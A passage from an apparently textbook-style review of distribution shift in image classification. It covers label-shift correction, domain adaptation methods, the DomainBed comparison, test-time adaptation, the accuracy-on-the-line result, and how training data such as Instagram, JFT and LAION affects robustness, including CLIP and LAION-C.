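In the example, $w$ is about 99 for pneumonia and 0.90 for its absence. Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier with these ratios as importance weights. They trained their CIFAR-10 networks for only ten passes, when the weights still had an effect. An alternative that avoids retraining is to multiply the predicted probabilities by the ratios and rescale them to add up to 1. An X-ray with a 10% probability of pneumonia under the old rate then has a probability of

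$$\frac{0.10\times99}{0.10\times99+0.90\times0.90}\approx 92\%$$

This works only if the original probabilities are well calibrated, although estimating $w$ does not require calibration because it uses only the predicted classes. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes another estimator, which treats the predicted probabilities as correct and finds the class frequencies that make the test data most likely.

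Lipton's method needs training examples of every class that occurs in the test data, and a classifier that can tell the classes apart. In the two-class case, the calculation divides by the difference between the two flagging rates. An error of one percentage point in the share flagged therefore becomes an error of two points in $r$ if that difference is 0.5, and 20 points if it is 0.05.

A more serious danger is that the images have changed too. If a new scanner made the detector flag 5% of all patients while the disease stayed rare, the equation would still give 9.9%, and the correction would cause even more false alarms. To check for this, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the training images by $w$ and testing whether they then match the unlabelled test images.

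### Learning features that hold across domains

**Domain-adversarial training** tries to make a network's internal features the same for training and test images. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, attach two outputs to the same internal layers. One predicts the class, using labelled training images, and the other predicts whether an image came from the training set or the test set. During backpropagation, a gradient reversal layer multiplies the second output's gradient by a negative number before it reaches the shared layers. The second output therefore gets better at telling the two sets apart, while the shared layers change to make this harder. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the goal as features that distinguish the classes but not the domains. This reduces the divergence term in the Ben-David bound but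 not the error of the best joint classifier, and the method can fail when class frequencies differ. Suppose that 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images show cats. If the features match perfectly, the network predicts "cat" equally often in both sets, so a network that classifies every training image correctly gets at least 60% of the test images wrong. The network is also suited only to the test distribution whose images it trained with, as *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) points out.

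**Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM) needs no test images, but it needs labelled training data from at least two domains. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. In their test, Colored MNIST, a network must judge whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020, *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*). Ordinary training favours colour over the digit's shape because colour is right 85% of the time on average and shape only 75%. IRM should reject colour because its reliability differs between the two training domains, and a network that used only shape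 would score 75% in all three domains. The exact condition is too hard to impose on a neural network, so the practical version adds a penalty that approximates it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found variants of Colored MNIST in which this version fails, most clearly when colour is the reliable cue and shape is not.

**Group distributionally robust optimisation** (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, minimises the error in the worst group instead of the average error: $\min_f\max_d R_d(f)$, where $R_d$ is the risk in group $d$. During training, it gives more weight to groups with larger errors, so the developer must know which group each training image belongs to. If one network gets 4% of a large group wrong and 30% of a small group that makes up 5% of the data, while another gets 6% and 10% wrong, ordinary training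 would select the first because its average error is lower (5.3% against 6.2%). Group DRO would select the second because its worst-group error is lower (10% against 30%). A low worst-group error also guarantees a low error on any new mixture of the same groups, but not on a group that was absent from training. Byrd and Lipton's result suggests that the group weights have little effect in practice once a network fits every training image, because no group then has a large training loss.

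### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for learning from several domains, but each paper used its own networks and settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods, including ordinary training, on seven datasets under the same conditions. Their test program, DomainBed, trains networks on all but one of a dataset's domains and tests them on the one left out. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

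They also asked how a developer should choose the settings without labelled images from the test domain. The developer can use held-out images from the training domains or leave out each training domain in turn. For comparison only, they also chose settings using labelled images from the test domain. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets. The CORAL method matches the means and covariances of features across domains.

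| Method | Held-out training images | Leaving out a training domain | Labelled test-domain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison. They suspect that their larger network (a ResNet-50 for most datasets), strong augmentation and careful tuning explain the strong result, which would mean that earlier papers had compared their methods with weak baselines.

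IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2% against 58.5% for ordinary training. On the other six datasets it averaged about 69%, against 70.7% for ordinary training. When the researchers chose settings using the training domains, IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST disappeared (51.8% against 52.0%). A developer without labelled test images would therefore have missed the settings that gave IRM its lead.

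DomainBed is strong evidence that these methods do not reliably improve accuracy in an unseen domain. It is weaker evidence about their other uses. Domain-adversarial training had no unlabelled test images in DomainBed, so it could only match the training domains to each other. Group DRO is meant to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group seen in training, as in the CivilComments task in WILDS, which DomainBed does not measure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also do not rule out that some method could do better with further work.

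### Test-time training

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, adapt the network to a single test image without knowing anything about the shift in advance. They rely on the task of predicting rotations, which also helps as an extra task in ordinary training. The method has these steps:

1. Train a network with shared early layers and two output branches, one for the class and one for the angle of rotation.
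2. When a test image arrives, make randomly cropped and mirrored copies, rotate them, and adjust the shared layers for ten steps to predict the angles better.
3. Classify the image with the adjusted layers.
4. Discard the adjustments before the next image.

Step 2 improves classification only if changes that help with the rotation task also tend to help with classification. On video frames, for example, accuracy rose from 14.7% to 21.6% for dogs but only from 67.9% to 70.2% for airplanes, for which the direction "up" is less informative. The ten extra training steps also make each prediction much slower.

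An online version takes one step per image and keeps the adjustments, so the network can gradually learn about the corruption. This assumes that the shift stays the same or changes smoothly. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was still rising after 50,000 images. On the strongest CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the online version's published errors average 20.4%, compared with 22.6% for a related domain-adaptation method that had all the unlabelled test images during training. Sun and colleagues suggest that the domain-adaptation method had to find features that suit both clean and corrupted images, whereas their network could forget the clean ones. The online version still did worse on impulse noise (30.6% against 20.8%) and contrast.

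Sun and colleagues made two choices that matter for later work. They replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation because a batch made of copies of one image gives poor estimates of the statistics that batch normalisation needs. Group normalisation computes its statistics within each image. They also shuffled the test images before every online test so their order could not affect the result.

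### Small, ordered and mixed test streams

Later methods, called test-time adaptation, update a trained network as unlabelled images arrive. In practice, the images rarely arrive in random order. A camera trap, for example, may record the same herd for an hour before the weather changes. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) classifies streams by whether the shift stays constant or changes over time, and by whether the classes arrive at random or in unbalanced batches. It describes a changing shift with unbalanced batches as the most realistic setting.

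Small batches cause some of the worst failures. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that with one image at a time, all methods for continually changing shifts fall to about 0.1% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The network keeps updating itself from poor estimates, and the errors build up. One remedy is to reset it to its original weights from time to time. The paper's own method also decides when to reset and which parts. These are accuracies on one stream of slowly changing corruptions:

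| Method | 2 images per batch | 4 images per batch |
|---|---|---|
| ROID, an existing adaptation method | 0.13% | 16.91% |
| ROID with simple resets | 5.87% | 17.85% |
| ROID with the paper's resets | 6.46% | 25.58% |

Resets prevent total collapse, but they still leave the network useless, with an accuracy of 6%. The paper advises collecting images until there are enough for a proper batch. *The Golden Subspace* (2026), which presents another adaptation method, recommends at least 16 to 32 images, close to the number at which re-estimated batch statistics level off.

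A driverless car cannot wait for a batch of images before adapting. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adapts to one image at a time. Before any test image arrives, the method uses the trained network's final layer to set a fixed target for each class, so the targets cannot drift along with the network's mistakes. It also stores one image per predicted class and resets the network if reclassifying these images shows that it has collapsed. At batch size 1, the method had the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C in all 16 combinations of network, test protocol and stream order. Single-image adaptation can therefore work on the standard corruptions, but these benchmarks don't test natural shifts such as images from a new hospital.

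Test streams ordered by class distort batch statistics even when batches are large. If a filter's output averages 2 on cats and 0 on everything else, re-estimating normalisation on a batch of only cats subtracts 2 and removes the signal that identified them. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) regrouped the same video clips of human actions into batches ranging from random to single-class. A network without adaptation scored the same every time because it classified each clip independently. The paper's own method did best under every order when adapting from one video collection to another, but when the two collections were swapped, its advantage came mainly from strongly ordered streams.

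When a batch mixes corruptions, no single correction suits all the images. If a filter's mean shifts from 0 to −1 in fog and to 1 in glare, a batch with equal numbers of each still has a mean of 0, so re-estimating the mean changes nothing. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) tested batches of 64 images that combined several corruptions at the highest severity. It reports a 16% improvement over one earlier adaptation method, RoTTA, and about 5% over another, DeYO.

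Schneider and colleagues had already measured the problem for simple re-estimation by shuffling all the corruptions and severities in ImageNet-C together. Adaptation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, while a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and no adaptation had an error of 57.3%.

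## Large training sets and robustness to natural shifts

Researchers tested most of these remedies on photographs altered by software, so a developer needs to know whether better accuracy under artificial noise and fog carries over to natural shifts, such as new places, styles and cameras. Comparisons between networks need to account for accuracy on ordinary test images, because a network that is more accurate on those is usually more accurate on shifted images too.

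### The accuracy line

When many networks' accuracy on a shifted test set is plotted against their accuracy on the ordinary one, the points often fall close to a line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and found such lines for many shifts. The fit is best when each accuracy $a$ is converted to $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On that scale $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.984 for the satellite images of FMoW and 0.990 for fog in CIFAR-10-C. Changing a network's size, its settings, the length of training or the number of training images moved its point along the line but not off it.

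A simple model shows how a line can arise. Suppose there are two equally common classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and the images of each scatter around the point $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

$$\text{acc}_P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

Now let the shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and also push the class centres some distance in a random direction. With thousands of pixel values, a random direction has almost no overlap with $\theta$, so the push hardly matters, and

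$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q)\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P)$$

If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 81.5% and one with 98% falls to 92.5%. The more accurate classifier loses fewer percentage points, as Recht and colleagues found on ImageNetV2.

Some shifts don't follow this pattern. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, $R^2$ was only 0.44. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, while this noise is equally strong in all of them, so how much it hurts a network depends on which directions the network uses. When Miller and colleagues made the noise vary across directions as the images do, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. On the tumour patches of Camelyon17, networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined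 with irrelevant features can reverse the slope, so that networks with better ordinary accuracy do worse under the shift.

### Effective robustness

Where a line exists, it provides a baseline. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues fit it to 78 networks that trained only on ImageNet and without any special method for robustness. They then define the effective robustness of a network $f$ as its height above the line:

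$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_Q(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_P(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta(a)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary accuracy of $a$. For example, one of their networks classified 88.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The line predicts that it would score 79.7% on ImageNetV2, a loss of 8.6 points. It scored 80.8%, a loss of only 7.5 points, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points. Unlike relative mCE, this measure does not assume that accurate and inaccurate networks should lose the same number of points.

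A network can be well above the line and still be a bad choice. One test used short runs of similar video frames and counted a network as wrong if it misclassified any frame in the run. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 4.3 points above the line but 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this second difference, which they call relative robustness, and count a method as useful only if both figures are positive.

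### Corruption gains on new photographs

The study covered 204 ImageNet networks. These are some of its results, with accuracy under corruption averaged over a wide set of corruptions:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy under corruption | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 points |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 points |
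| ResNet-50 with stylized pictures and photographs | 74.6% | 47.9% | +0.6 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 49.7% | −0.3 points |
| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images | 82.7% | 60.8% | +1.6 points |

AugMix added 9 points under corruption but almost nothing to effective robustness on ImageNetV2, where its accuracy rose by little more than its higher ordinary accuracy predicts. The effective robustness of the ordinary ResNet-50s in the study ranges from −0.8 to +0.3, so a difference of 0.3 means little.

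Across networks with a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness to ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Corruption robustness correlated more strongly with accuracy on still frames from videos (0.61), but had almost no relation to accuracy on ObjectNet.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, was slightly below the line. Size alone does not seem to improve robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, or on fewer of its classes, accuracy fell but the networks stayed on the line. Under the model of the line, a possible reason is that more images from the same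 source give the network no information about the direction of a future shift, whereas images from elsewhere might.

### Changes of style, place and camera

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that robustness methods fail on natural shifts. They built four test sets:

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
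- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs from Flickr that were already blurry.
- StreetView StoreFronts has pictures of shops, with separate tests for another country, earlier years and an older camera.
- DeepFashion Remixed has pictures of clothes that differ from the training pictures in size, viewpoint, zoom or how much of the garment is hidden.

They also introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training picture through an image-to-image network while a program disturbs that network's weights and inner values. These are the error rates of a ResNet-50:

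| Training | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Shops in North America | Shops in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

Combining AugMix with DeepAugment lowered the error on ImageNet-R further, to 53.2%. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real blurry photographs. But error roughly doubled on photographs from France regardless of the training method, probably because the buildings and shopfronts look different there. The older camera and the earlier years raised error by less than 2 points, which left little room for improvement. On the clothing images, no method improved scores under shift by more than its improvement on ordinary images would explain.

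The two teams disagree less than it appears from their papers. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their own tests and found the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment 11.2 points above the line. Gains on corruptions carry over to natural shifts that also alter texture or fine detail, as blur and paintings do, but mostly not to shifts where the objects themselves look different or that come from a new selection of ordinary photographs. One would expect this from Mintun and colleagues' work on similar corruptions.

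### Pretraining on Instagram images

Larger training sets had already produced the best corruption scores before AugMix appeared. Facebook trained several ResNeXt networks to predict the hashtags on about a billion Instagram images (3.5 billion in some papers), then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Training on hashtags is weak supervision because nobody checks whether a hashtag describes the picture.

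Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, compared two networks of identical design:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 79.3% | 66.6 | 91.1 | 25.9% |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram first | 82.2% | 51.7 | 65.6 | 39.1% |
| Largest version, Instagram first | 85.4% | 45.7 | 61.8 | 42.8% |

The drop in mCE from 66.6 to 51.7 corresponds to about 12 points of plain error, four times the gain in ordinary accuracy. On ImageNetV2, the same pretraining moved the network by only about 2 points relative to the line. Shape bias rose but stayed far below people's, so a network can become much more robust to corruption while still classifying most images by texture when texture and shape conflict.

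The apparent resistance to attack mostly disappeared when the attack used more steps. The first Instagram network kept 34.4% accuracy against a 10-step attack, but only 0.1% against a 50-step attack.

### Noisy Student

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used extra images without any labels. The method appeared in November 2019, a month before AugMix, and works as follows:

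1. Train a network, the teacher, on the labelled images of ImageNet.
2. Select unlabelled images that probably show an ImageNet class. The team started from the 300 million images of JFT and kept those that a small ImageNet network classified with more than 30% confidence, up to 130,000 per class. They repeated images in classes that had too few.
3. Let the teacher compute class probabilities for these images, undistorted.
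4. Train a student network of equal or larger size on both sets. During this training, distort the images with random operations and switch off random parts of the student.
5. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 3.

The student sees a distorted picture and has to match the teacher's output for the clean version. This trains it to give stable predictions, as AugMix's consistency loss does, but on millions of additional pictures. Without the noise in step 4, a student of the same size could simply copy its teacher. In one test with a teacher at 84.0% accuracy, the student reached 85.1% when the team distorted the unlabelled images and switched off parts of the student, and 84.3% when they did neither.

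The best network came from three rounds. The paper's later revision reports 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet and an mCE of 28.3 for this network, compared with 85.5% and 42.5 for the same design without the method. The largest Instagram network had an mCE of 45.7. The method raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 66.6% to 77.8%. Its random operations include changes of brightness and contrast, which are also among the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, so the test was not entirely new to the network, but two overlapping corruptions cannot account for a gain of that size.

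This network, also used in the worked example above, had the best corruption score of its time and an effective robustness of 1.1 points on ImageNetV2.

### CLIP and the variety of its training data

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar for an image and the other captions in the batch. To classify an image, a program compares the image's list with the list for a phrase describing each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class with the most similar list. CLIP can therefore classify ImageNet images without training on ImageNet's labels, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

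Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the CLIP models lose about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible reasons for the difference: the number of training images, their variety, the captions used in training, the text phrases used in testing, and the loss function. The earlier experiments with parts of ImageNet had already made the number of images an unlikely explanation.

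To test whether captions add robustness, they needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced ImageNet pictures back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. The text named the correct class for 94% of these images. Networks trained CLIP-style on the captions fell close to the same line as networks trained in the ordinary way on the labels, so captions by themselves added no robustness.

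In the second experiment, the team instead took 15 million captioned Flickr images from a collection called YFCC, searched the captions for class names, and then discarded the text. Training on these images without a language model performed as well as CLIP training on the same collection. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its more varied training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use pictures that nobody has sorted into classes. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that networks trained with other losses on images and text are also robust, which again suggests that CLIP's particular loss is not the main cause.

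The evidence that the images are the cause of the robustness is strong, but it has two limitations. The best caption-trained network in the first experiment classified only 31.5% of ImageNet images correctly, so the experiment could have missed an effect of language that appears only in much better networks. The experiments also compare whole training sets, which differ in more than the variety of their images.

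Part of CLIP's advantage may come from never having specialised in ImageNet. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 pictures without training them on CIFAR-10. These networks lost accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set, but less than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. Fang's team also cites research by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning.

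### Generalisation or familiar test conditions

A network trained on a large web collection may do well on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R simply because it has trained on foggy, compressed and painted pictures. In 2021, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues did not give Instagram pretraining credit for its gains on ImageNet-R, because Instagram has many renditions and ImageNet excludes them.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, looked for such overlap in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They searched for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. They then designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web, each at five strengths. The test applies these to 273 ImageNet validation images from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and fruit, for a total of about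 131,000 distorted pictures.

To check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, the team fine-tuned a large vision transformer on ImageNet training images with the same distortions. The network had already trained on two billion LAION images and on ImageNet:

| Distortion | What it does | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
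| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as bent vertical line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over the picture | 24.6% | 67.4% |
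| None | | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The distorted pictures therefore still contain enough information to classify them, and much of the loss in accuracy comes from the distortions being new to the network. But even before fine-tuning, the network averaged 57% accuracy over the six distortions, compared with about 6% for guessing, so it had learned something that carries over to conditions that were probably not in its training data.

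Fifty-eight vision networks had high, closely grouped scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C were lower and varied widely. Low scores alone do not show that a test is unlike a network's training data, since the test may just be hard. A second measure, FID, compares the statistics of a network's activations on two sets of images and is higher when the sets are less similar. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

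LAION-C does not settle how much of CLIP's success depends on overlap, and two papers by Mayilvahanan and colleagues address this by changing the training data. In 2023 they retrained CLIP after removing the LAION images most similar to the usual test sets. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images cannot explain most of CLIP's robustness. In 2024 they trained CLIP only on natural photographs from LAION, and it lost much of its usual accuracy on drawings and other renditions. The results are compatible because removing the closest matches to the test sketches leaves many other sketches in the training set. Networks like CLIP generalise to new pictures in a familiar style but perform much worse on a style that is missing from training.

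### People and networks on LAION-C

In the same study, 19 people classified distorted pictures in a dark laboratory over 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. On mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the best network did about as well as the best person, though people beat every network on the strongest vertical lines. On stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard, the best network did far better. In the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, people had done better than ordinary networks on most distortions.

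The comparison somewhat favours the networks because it uses the best of 58 networks and the best of 19 people for each distortion, but the change since 2018 is too large for this to explain. However, the networks still do not work like people. Li, Klein and colleagues measured whether people and networks fail on the same pictures, with a score of 1 for identical errors and 0 for no more agreement than chance. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.4, similar to those for older networks.

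### Where newer networks still lose accuracy

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general models that accept text and images, also had considerable trouble with LAION-C. Both date from 2024 and are several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to the multimodal models in use at the end of 2026.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used the corruptions of ImageNet-C, the renditions of ImageNet-R, geometric masks, pasted objects and random changes. The paper calls these attacks, but none of them needs any access to the network's weights. Its main measure is the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong after the change. With $n$ for the number of training images, the fitted average was

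$$\text{failure rate}=55.5-3.16\,\log_{10}n\ \text{ percent}$$

By this formula, increasing the training set from 1.2 million images to 22 billion lowers the failure rate only from about 36% to 23%. Some of that drop is probably due to network size, since larger training sets tended to be used with larger networks. A tenfold increase in the number of weights was associated with a 13.4-point drop in the failure rate, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data.

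The largest version of DINOv2, trained without labels on a carefully selected image collection, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models, trained on images and text, nearly matched it but used about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would predict, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of uncurated web data. These results fit the finding that the choice of images matters more than their number, although DINOv2 also differs from CLIP in its training objective.

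Six people also classified pictures from ten easily distinguished classes under a geometric mask. They scored above 93% even with the densest mask, while several of the five networks tested got much worse under the faintest one. In LAION-C, by contrast, the best network was far better than people at recognising objects behind geometric shapes. The test conditions explain much of the difference, because here people had unlimited time, only five networks were compared, and the team had chosen a mask that fooled some networks especially often. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on masked pictures made it much more robust, and the improvement carried over to masks with a different structure but not to masks in new colours.
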